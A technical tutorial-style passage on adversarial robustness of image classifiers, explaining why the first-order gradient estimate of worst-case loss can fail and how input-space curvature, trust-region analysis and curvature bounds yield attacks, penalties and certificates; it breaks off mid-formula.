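# Higher-order terms and curvature: why a small input gradient does not guarantee a small worst-case loss

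## The worst-case loss and its first-order estimate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern that moved each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The network then labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the two pictures and points out that a person sees no difference between them. Random noise of the same size would usually change the output very little, because the effects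 of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel.

To measure how vulnerable a classifier is, one first has to fix what the attacker may do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this *threat model* as the set of all valid images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and it means nothing without a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single pixel value moves. Under it the attacker may move every value at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$, so the allowed set is really a box. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and there the allowed set is a ball in the everyday sense. (The field calls both of them balls.)

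The usual $\ell_\infty$ radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels. The usual $\ell_2$ radii are 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Radii are not comparable across norms. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, well outside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 adversarially trained models, accordingly treats the $\ell_2$ setting on CIFAR-10 as the weaker threat.

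Now write $\ell(x)$ for the loss of a network on image $x$ with its correct label, holding the weights fixed. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The *worst-case loss* is the highest value an attacker can reach inside the ball:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta).$$

If this maximum is below $\log 2\approx 0.69$, the correct class has probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can change the predicted class.

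Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximum the target of training. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

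The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a deep network, as a function of $\delta$, has many separate peaks inside the ball. No formula gives the highest peak, and an ascent from any one starting point may end at a lower one. In practice, researchers run an attack and use the loss it reaches as an estimate. This estimate is a lower bound on the true maximum because it is the loss at a single point in the ball.

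Mądry and colleagues started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. They found many distinct local maxima of the loss, with nearly the same value and no outliers. This is decent evidence that the lower bound from such a search is close to the true worst-case loss, though they concede that an isolated, much higher maximum could exist where gradient methods do not find it.

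### Attacks and robust accuracy

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it, and made the panda example with it, under the name *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It feeds the image through the network, computes the loss, and backpropagates to the pixels instead of the weights. The result is the input gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$, one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full radius:

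$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\ell(x)\big).$$

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the standard stronger attack, takes many small steps. (It climbs the loss; the name comes from descending its negative.) For the $\ell_\infty$ norm it runs like this:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move each pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
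3. If any value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, clip it back. This is the projection.
4. Go back to step 2, a fixed number of times.

PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance, while PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, which helps whenever the gradient changes across the ball.

Adversarial training uses PGD to perturb each batch of images against the current weights, then does an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maximisers, because the weight gradient at the worst point is then also a gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 8 levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each.

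*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius. It depends on the attack: the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Since a better attack can always lower the figure, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that no perturbation within the radius can cause the network to misclassify.

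PGD has weaknesses of its own. Croce and Hein trace many inflated robustness figures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is almost certain of the correct class. Their remedy, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes to the model:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halves the step when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
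- Auto-PGD on a different loss, built from ratios of gaps between the network's raw class scores, so that rescaling the scores changes nothing. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients. This helps against *gradient masking*, where gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain.

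An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. AutoAttack is still the standard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

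### The first-order estimate

Attacks find points with a high loss, but they give no expression for the maximum that one could study or train on directly. A Taylor expansion does, approximately. Write $g=\nabla\ell(x)$. Then

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\text{(terms of second order and higher)}.$$

Drop the higher terms and maximise what is left. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the attacker picks each $\delta_i$ separately, subject only to $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is then at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up over all pixel values gives

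$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

The maximising $\delta$ is precisely the FGSM step. So FGSM is no rough heuristic for the linearised problem: it solves it exactly. (This ignores the limits of the pixel range. A value that is already fully white cannot go higher.)

Under the $\ell_2$ norm the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g\cdot\delta\le\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, and the best step is $\delta=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, straight along the gradient. Both cases follow one pattern. The *dual norm* of $g$ is the largest value of $g\cdot u$ over all $u$ of norm at most 1. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. For any norm, then,

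$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_* ,$$

with the star marking the dual norm. This is the first-order estimate, in the form that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state it.

The $\ell_1$ norm explains how invisible changes can add up. Suppose the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have an average absolute value of 0.01. At a radius of 8/255, each pixel value then adds about 0.0003 to the loss on average, and together they add 0.96. This exceeds $\log 2$, the loss below which an image is safe. The contributions from random noise differ in sign, so they largely cancel.

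### The gradient penalty and what it costs

If the estimate were accurate, nobody would need to search for the worst point during training. One could minimise the estimate itself:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*\big],$$

with $\lambda=\varepsilon$ if one takes the formula literally. The second term is a *gradient penalty*. It looks only at the unperturbed image and punishes a steep loss there.

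Penalising the input gradient is an older idea than adversarial examples. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces it to Drucker and Le Cun, who penalised the gradient's squared $\ell_2$ norm in the early 1990s under the name "double backpropagation". Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connect it to early adversarial training, in which Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step. To first order, the loss after the step is $\ell+\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so the mix is $\ell+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$, which is the clean loss plus a gradient penalty with weight $\varepsilon/2$.

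The squared version can also be derived, as Finlay and Oberman (2019) show in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. The derivation replaces the hard limit on $\|\delta\|$ with a penalty of $\|\delta\|^2/2c$, where $c$ is a constant. In the linearised problem, the net gain from a perturbation of size $t$ is then at most $t\|g\|_*-t^2/2c$. This bound is largest at $t=c\|g\|_*$, where it equals $\tfrac{c}{2}\|g\|_*^2$.

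The penalty adds computation because it is built from a derivative with respect to the pixels, and a weight update needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. The software has to backpropagate to the pixels, keep that whole computation in memory, and then backpropagate through it. Adversarial training avoids this double differentiation but needs extra computation for the search. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all of adversarial training's extra computation over ordinary training to the gradient steps of the inner maximisation.

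Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, timed the alternatives on a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, using the same eight graphics processors throughout:

| Training method | Network passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, PGD with 3 steps | 8 | 2.94 |

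Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes two more, so the seven-step recipe of Mądry and colleagues needs 16 passes. A gradient penalty therefore saves more computation when it replaces an attack with more steps. Finlay and Oberman reduce the computation further by avoiding double backpropagation. They move a small distance $h$ along the gradient direction, measure how much the loss rises, divide by $h$ and square the result. With this method, training on ImageNet took only 50% longer than ordinary training.

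### Two Hessians

The first term that the estimate drops is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, the table of second derivatives

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input has 3,072 rows and columns. It describes how fast the input gradient changes as the image changes, which is called *input-space curvature*. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, stress that this is not the Hessian with respect to the weights. The two are easy to confuse because a large literature on "flat minima" and "sharpness" concerns the weight Hessian and uses much the same vocabulary.

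Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, describe adversarial training as flattening the loss with respect to the data while sharpening it with respect to the weights. They prove the sharpening for logistic regression and also observe it in experiments with ResNet-18, a common image network.

The weight Hessian also depends on which weights are used to represent a function. In a ReLU network, whose units output either zero or their input, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can change the weight Hessian without changing any output. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) gives an example in which rescaling changed the largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) presents a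 counterexample that violates a robustness certificate based on a weight-flatness measure by a factor of more than 210. By contrast, two networks that compute the same function have the same input Hessian. From here on, "curvature" and "Hessian" refer to the input unless the weights are named.

The derivation does not show that the dropped terms are small at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman list a small linear approximation error as a condition for robustness, separate from small gradients. If the loss were linear across the ball, no attack, including PGD, could improve on FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested both attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 4/255. The network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20.

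## What the gradient term leaves out

Call the part that the first-order estimate misses the *remainder*. It is the true worst-case loss minus the estimate:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;-\;\ell(x)\;-\;\varepsilon\|g\|_* .$$

Start with the $\ell_2$ norm and a loss that has two continuous derivatives. Taylor's theorem has an exact form, with no trailing "higher terms": for every $\delta$ there is some $t$ between 0 and 1 such that

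$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x+t\delta)\,\delta .$$

The catch is that the Hessian belongs to an unknown point on the way from $x$ to $x+\delta$. But $\delta^\top H\delta$ never exceeds $\|\delta\|_2^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H$, so it is enough to know the largest eigenvalue that occurs anywhere in the ball. Write $M$ for it (or zero, if all eigenvalues are negative) and $m$ for the smallest eigenvalue in the ball. Then

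$$\tfrac12\varepsilon^2 m\;\le\;R(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\tfrac12\varepsilon^2 M .$$

The lower bound comes from trying one particular perturbation, the full step along the gradient.

The remainder can have either sign. For a one-dimensional loss with slope 2 at the input and a radius of 1, the first-order estimate of the rise is 2 whatever the curvature. If the loss is $\ell_0+2s+s^2$, the true rise is 3 and the remainder is $+1$. If it is $\ell_0+2s-s^2$, the true rise is 1 and the remainder is $-1$. The second derivatives are $\pm2$, so both cases sit exactly at the bounds. A negative remainder is harmless for a defender because the estimate then overstates the rise. A positive one means that the worst-case loss is higher than the quantity that training has been pushing down. When the loss is convex across the ball, the remainder is never negative.

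The same argument gives a much weaker bound for an $\ell_\infty$ box. A corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ from the centre, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so $d\varepsilon^2$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ in the bound. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $d\varepsilon^2$ is 3.02, compared with an $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.25 for the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. With the same largest eigenvalue, the bound on the remainder is therefore about twelve times larger.

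### The crossover radius

Move a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient and write $\kappa$ for the curvature in that direction, $g^\top Hg/\|g\|^2$. The first-order term adds $\varepsilon\|g\|$ to the loss and the second-order term adds $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\kappa$. The two are equal at

$$\varepsilon_c=\frac{2\|g\|}{\kappa}.$$

The ratio of the second term to the first is $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_c$. The curvature therefore adds a tenth of the linear rise at a tenth of the crossover radius, and three times the linear rise at three times that radius.

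The crossover radius is proportional to the gradient norm, so if training cuts the gradient tenfold and leaves the curvature alone, the radius also falls tenfold. A gradient penalty that reduces the gradient but not the curvature therefore shrinks the region in which its own approximation holds. To prevent this, the curvature has to stay small relative to the gradient. The usual measure is the *normalised curvature*, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$ divided by $\|g\|$. The crossover radius is never less than 2 divided by this number.

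### Solving the quadratic model

One can go a step further than comparing sizes and ask for the worst perturbation when the loss is exactly quadratic:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta .$$

This looks hard, because $H$ may have positive and negative eigenvalues and the objective may have several local peaks. It is in fact easy. Optimisation researchers call it the trust-region problem, and Moré and Sorensen, in *Computing a Trust Region Step*, described an algorithm that needed 1.6 iterations on average in their tests. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives their characterisation of the solution for minimisation. Turned round for an attacker who maximises, it reads: a perturbation $\delta$ inside the ball is a global maximiser exactly when some number $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

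$$(\lambda I-H)\,\delta=g,\qquad \lambda\ge\lambda_1,\qquad \lambda\,(\varepsilon-\|\delta\|)=0,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue of $H$.

We can show that these conditions are sufficient by adding $\tfrac12\lambda(\varepsilon^2-\|\delta'\|^2)$ to the objective at each point $\delta'$ in the ball. This term is never negative there, so the new objective is at least as large as the original. Its Hessian is $H-\lambda I$, which has no positive eigenvalue, so the new objective is concave and any stationary point maximizes it. The first condition makes $\delta$ a stationary point, and the third makes the added term zero at $\delta$. The original objective is therefore no larger at any other point in the ball than at $\delta$.

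In the eigenvector coordinates of $H$, the solution is $\delta_i=g_i/(\lambda-\lambda_i)$. When the radius is tiny, $\lambda$ is huge, so the eigenvalues hardly matter and $\delta$ points along the gradient. As the radius grows, $\lambda$ falls towards $\lambda_1$ and the denominator for the most curved direction approaches zero, so $\delta$ turns towards that direction even if the gradient's component along it is small.

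A two-dimensional case shows how large the effect can be. Let $g=(1,\,0.1)$, with curvature 0 in the first direction and 10 in the second. At a radius of 0.51, the solution has $\lambda=10.2$ and $\delta=(0.098,\,0.5)$, which is about 73° from the gradient. The loss rises by 1.40, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.51 and a rise of 0.52 for a step of the same length along the gradient. The crossover radius $2\|g\|/\kappa$ is 20, because the curvature $\kappa$ along the gradient is only 0.1. This radius marks where curvature dominates on the gradient path, but another direction may give a larger rise in loss at a much smaller radius.

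If the gradient has no component at all along the top eigenvector, $\delta$ may still be too short when $\lambda$ reaches $\lambda_1$. *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems* (2015) gives the standard name for this situation, the "hard case". The solution then adds as much of the top eigenvector as the radius allows. With a gradient of exactly zero, the whole perturbation is $\pm\varepsilon$ times that eigenvector, and the loss rises by

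$$\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1 ,$$

although the first-order estimate of the rise is zero.

A zero gradient occurs in practice in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), which trains networks to give similar outputs at $x$ and at nearby points without using labels. Its objective is the divergence between the outputs at $x$ and $x+\delta$. This divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero for every network and every image, and a gradient penalty would have no effect. The method instead uses the top eigenvector of the Hessian $H$, found by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $H$ until the most curved direction dominates.

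Maximizing the quadratic model over an $\ell_\infty$ box is still easy if $H$ has no positive eigenvalue. Otherwise it is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves all instances in polynomial time unless P equals NP. *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) adds that even approximating a local optimum is NP-hard.

*Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, gives a short proof that maximising the quadratic term over a box is at least as hard as MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each vertex a pixel value of $+1$ or $-1$ according to its group, and let $H_{ij}=-1$ for every edge and 0 elsewhere. Then $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ is the number of edges between the groups minus the number within them. Since $H$ has zeros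 on its diagonal, the objective is linear in each pixel value separately, so some corner of the box is always optimal, and finding the best corner solves MAX-CUT. This result concerns the worst instances, and PGD may still do well on the Hessians that image networks have.

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) bases a training penalty on the quadratic model. Because maximizing that model over the box is hard, the paper replaces the box with the ball that encloses it. This gives a valid upper bound on the maximum over the box, but a loose one, because in high dimension nearly all of the ball's volume lies outside the box. When the researchers ran PGD in both sets, it reached a loss of 76 in the box and 112 in the ball at the start of training, and 7.0 and 20.2 at the end.

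### The smallest perturbation that changes the class

So far the radius has been fixed and the loss unknown. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn the question round: under the quadratic model, how far must an attacker move to reach a given loss? Let $t$ be the loss at which the classifier starts to err ($\log 2$ for two classes and cross-entropy), and let $c=t-\ell(x)$ be the gap that the attacker has to close. Write $\nu$ for the top eigenvalue of $H$ at $x$, assumed positive, and $u$ for its eigenvector. A loss that starts with slope $p$ and bends upward at the rate $\nu$ has closed the gap after a distance of

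$$D(p)=\frac{\sqrt{p^2+2\nu c}-p}{\nu},$$

or simply $c/p$ if there is no curvature. Their Theorem 1 states that the length of the shortest fooling perturbation $r^*$ lies between two such distances:

$$D(\|g\|)\;\le\;\|r^*\|_2\;\le\;D(|g\cdot u|).$$

A perturbation of length $\alpha$ raises the quadratic model by at most $\|g\|\alpha+\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$, so a fooling perturbation needs this to be at least $c$. Solving the inequality for $\alpha$ gives the lower bound. The upper bound is the distance one has to move along $u$, with the sign chosen so that the gradient term is nonnegative, before the model rises by $c$. That move is itself a fooling perturbation, so the shortest one can't be longer.

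The following table gives values of the bounds for a gap of $c=1$. The two middle columns use a gradient of norm 1, and the upper bound assumes that the gradient's component along $u$ is 0.5. The last column uses a zero gradient, for which both bounds equal $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$.

| Top curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact distance with zero gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite |
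| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Removing the gradient has its full benefit only when there is no curvature. In the bottom row, where the curvature is 12, a gradient penalty that removes the gradient entirely moves the nearest error from between 0.33 and 0.37 out to 0.41. Removing the curvature instead, while keeping the gradient, moves it to at least 1.

The bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average component of the normalised gradient along $u$ was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, which also greatly reduced the curvature. For two random directions in the input space, it would be about 0.02. The bounds are therefore reasonably tight for real networks, to the extent that the quadratic model holds. That model uses the Hessian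 at $x$, and the theorem does not guarantee that this Hessian is useful for predicting the loss farther from $x$.

### A linear classifier with a curved loss

The first-order model of the loss fails even for a linear classifier. Take two classes labelled $y=\pm1$ and a linear score $w\cdot x+b$. The *margin* $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the classification is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. An attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most the *attack strength* $a=\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Because the score is linear, the worst-case loss is exactly $\log(1+e^{a-m})$.

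Let the margin be 5 and the attack strength 5. The ordinary loss is 0.007. The first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-5})+5\,\sigma(-5)\approx0.04,$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The second-order term brings the estimate to 0.12. In truth the attacker can push the margin to zero, which gives a loss of $\log2\approx0.69$. More terms help only slowly: the third-order estimate is 0.26 and the fourth-order one 0.43. With a slightly stronger attacker they don't help at all, because the Taylor series of this loss diverges once the attack strength exceeds $\sqrt{m^2+\pi^2}$, here about 5.9.

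The gradient-based estimate of the worst-case loss is poor beyond the crossover radius, however small the gradient is. The gradient norm is $\sigma(-m)\|w\|$ and the curvature along the gradient is $\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(m)\|w\|^2$. Both contain the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which is tiny for a confident prediction but cancels in their ratio. The crossover therefore comes at an attack strength of $2/\sigma(m)$, which is about 2 for any confidently classified input.

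Training can exploit this. Multiply $w$ and $b$ by a factor $s$. The decision boundary stays where it was, so exactly the same perturbations fool the classifier as before. The margin becomes $sm$ and the attack strength $sa$. The ordinary loss is now about $e^{-sm}$ and the gradient penalty about $sa\,e^{-sm}$, and both tend to zero as $s$ grows. The worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{s(a-m)})$, which grows without limit if the attack strength exceeds the margin. For a margin of 5 and an attack strength of 6:

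| Scale $s$ | Loss plus gradient penalty | True worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.047 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.00000005 | 4.02 |

The penalty pushes the weights in the right direction only when they are very small. In this example the worst-case loss is lowest at $s=0$, where the classifier abstains. Shrinking the weights reduces the penalised loss below $s\approx0.06$, but above that, increasing them reduces it. In practice weight decay or limited training time would eventually stop the growth, but the objective itself does not limit it.

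A second-order penalty has the same escape route, since the curvature at $x$ also vanishes exponentially. Ma and colleagues work through this logistic case, and they met the problem in real training. When they computed the gradient and Hessian at the clean image, their networks became nearly 100% confident and the penalty stopped having any effect. They then took one PGD step within half the radius and evaluated both derivatives there, at a less confident point, with the penalty covering the other half. (Saturation of this kind can also leave an attacker without a usable gradient.)

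### Linearising the logits instead

The linear classifier has no curvature of its own, so all the curvature in the example comes from the loss function. In general, let $z(x)$ be the network's raw class scores, the *logits*, and $L(z)$ the cross-entropy as a function of them. The chain rule splits the input Hessian in two:

$$H=J^\top\,\big(\nabla_z^2L\big)\,J\;+\;\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_x^2z_k ,$$

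where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. The first part is due to the bend in cross-entropy, and it is there even if the network is linear. The second part is due to the network. For a ReLU network it is zero at almost every point, since such a network is linear in pieces.

Cross-entropy has a simple, known formula, so one can linearise only the logits and put the result through the exact loss. For the linear classifier this gives $\log(1+e^{a-m})$, which is the true worst-case loss at every scale of the weights. Scaling up the weights therefore no longer makes the estimate too small.

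Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, do this for several classes. For each class $k$ they take the gap between its logit and that of the correct class $y$, and add the most that an attacker could gain on that gap to first order:

$$\log\sum_k\exp\Big(z_k-z_y+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x(z_k-z_y)\big\|_*\Big).$$

This needs a separate gradient for every wrong class, nine on CIFAR-10 instead of one. It also overestimates the loss in one respect, because it lets the attacker use a different best perturbation for each class, when a real attacker has to use a single one. This overestimate often offsets what the linearised logits miss.

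Bertsimas and colleagues compared the expression with the loss that PGD reached throughout training on 46 UCI datasets. The expression was at least as high as PGD's loss in 99% of cases at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, in 86% at 0.3 and in 79% at 1.0. These percentages somewhat overstate how often it bounds the worst-case loss, because PGD's loss is itself only a lower bound on the worst case. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the expression stayed much closer to the attacked loss at small radii than the ordinary gradient penalty did. It is still an estimate from one point and does not account for the curvature of the network itself.

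### A loss that is flat at the input

No expansion at a single point can be safe in general, whatever its order. Let $s$ be the distance from the input in some direction, in units of the radius, and suppose that the loss there is

$$\ell(s)=5\,e^{-5\,(1/s^2-1)},\qquad \ell(0)=0 .$$

Every derivative of this function at $s=0$ is zero, so a Taylor estimate of the worst-case loss is zero at any order. The actual loss is about 0.0000015 halfway to the edge, 1.5 at nine tenths of the radius, and 5 at the edge.

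The remainder bound from the start of the section still holds in this example because it uses the largest eigenvalue *anywhere in the ball*. For the loss to rise by 5 within a unit distance of a point where the gradient is zero, the second derivative must be at least 10 somewhere along the way. Here it reaches 350 at the edge, which can't be seen at the input.

An ordinary ReLU unit can do much the same as this contrived formula. Suppose the loss is again logistic and the margin is 5 at the input, and one unit switches on at nine tenths of the radius and lowers the margin at a rate of 100 per unit of $s$. The margin stays at 5 until $s=0.9$ and falls to $-5$ at the edge, so the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007. Before the unit switches on, it contributes nothing to any derivative of the loss or the logits, so the method of Bertsimas and colleagues also misses this increase.

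In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere. The logits bend only at kinks, where those derivatives do not exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore avoid the pointwise Hessian. They take the gradients at two points a finite distance $h$ apart and divide the difference by $h$, which captures kinks between the points. The result depends on the choice of $h$, and it misses any kink beyond the second point, like the one in the example.

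### From a curvature bound to a guarantee

If curvature over the whole ball matters, a proven limit on it would be useful. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive such a limit from a network's weights and use it to compute a *certificate*, a distance within which no $\ell_2$ perturbation can change the predicted class.

They work with logits rather than the loss. Let $f(x)$ be the correct class's logit minus that of a rival class, so that the decision boundary between them is where $f=0$. The exact certificate is the distance from the image $x_0$ to the nearest point on that boundary. Finding it is a non-convex problem, so Singla and Feizi replace the constraint $f=0$ with a multiple of $f$ in the objective:

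$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta f(x).$$

For every value of $\eta$, the result is a lower bound on half the squared distance. The bound is useful only if one can compute the minimum, and a limit on the curvature makes this possible. The objective has Hessian $I+\eta\nabla^2f$. If all eigenvalues of $\nabla^2f$ lie between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$, then for $\eta$ between $-1/M$ and $-1/m$ the objective is convex, and gradient methods find its minimum reliably. Singla and Feizi pick the $\eta$ in this range that gives the best bound. If the minimiser lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest adversarial example, and the certificate is exact.

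Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a certificate in closed form. If the gap to a rival class is $f(x_0)$ and the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance from $x_0$, then no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sqrt{\|\nabla f(x_0)\|^2+2K f(x_0)}-\|\nabla f(x_0)\|}{K}$$

can close it, and the smallest such value over all rivals is the certified radius. This is the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in different letters. The logit gap has replaced the loss gap, and a limit that holds everywhere has replaced the Hessian at one point. With that second change, a statement about a quadratic model becomes a theorem about the actual network.

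A small $K$ is hard to get. Singla and Feizi show that the Hessian of a logit is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the second derivative of the activation function, the sensitivity of that layer to the pixels (twice) and the sensitivity of the logit to that layer. They bound the sensitivities by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. The product is quick to compute, but it compounds the slack in each factor. On MNIST, the average certificate of ordinarily trained networks was 0.485 for two layers, 0.069 for three and 0.005 for four.

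Their remedy is to penalise the bound during training. With a small weight on the penalty, the average certificates rose to 0.85, 1.08 and 1.05, and the four-layer network's accuracy on clean images fell only from 98.4% to 97.4%. They computed the certificates on just 150 correctly classified test images, so the decimals are not very reliable. With a larger weight, the method solved the inner maximisation, which is intractable in general, and found the provably worst perturbation at radius 0.5 for every test image at all three depths. Without the penalty, it did this for 5% of images with two layers and for none with three or four.

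Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the main results. On MNIST at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi compare their certified accuracy with the best result from two methods that propagate bounds through the layers:

| Layers | Curvature certificate | Best layer-by-layer method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% |

The advantage shrinks with every added layer, as expected, since the bound loosens with depth. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the advantage with four layers was only 1.5 points. The method for deep networks also requires activations with a bounded second derivative, such as sigmoid, tanh or softplus, which excludes ReLU. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of these comparisons because shallow fully connected networks do poorly on it.

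Entesari and colleagues carry the approach to CIFAR-10. They bound curvature one layer at a time, with a rule that also covers convolutions and residual connections: if a layer $p$ feeds into a layer $q$, the gradient of the combination changes at a rate of at most

$$K_p\,S_q+K_q\,S_p^2 ,$$

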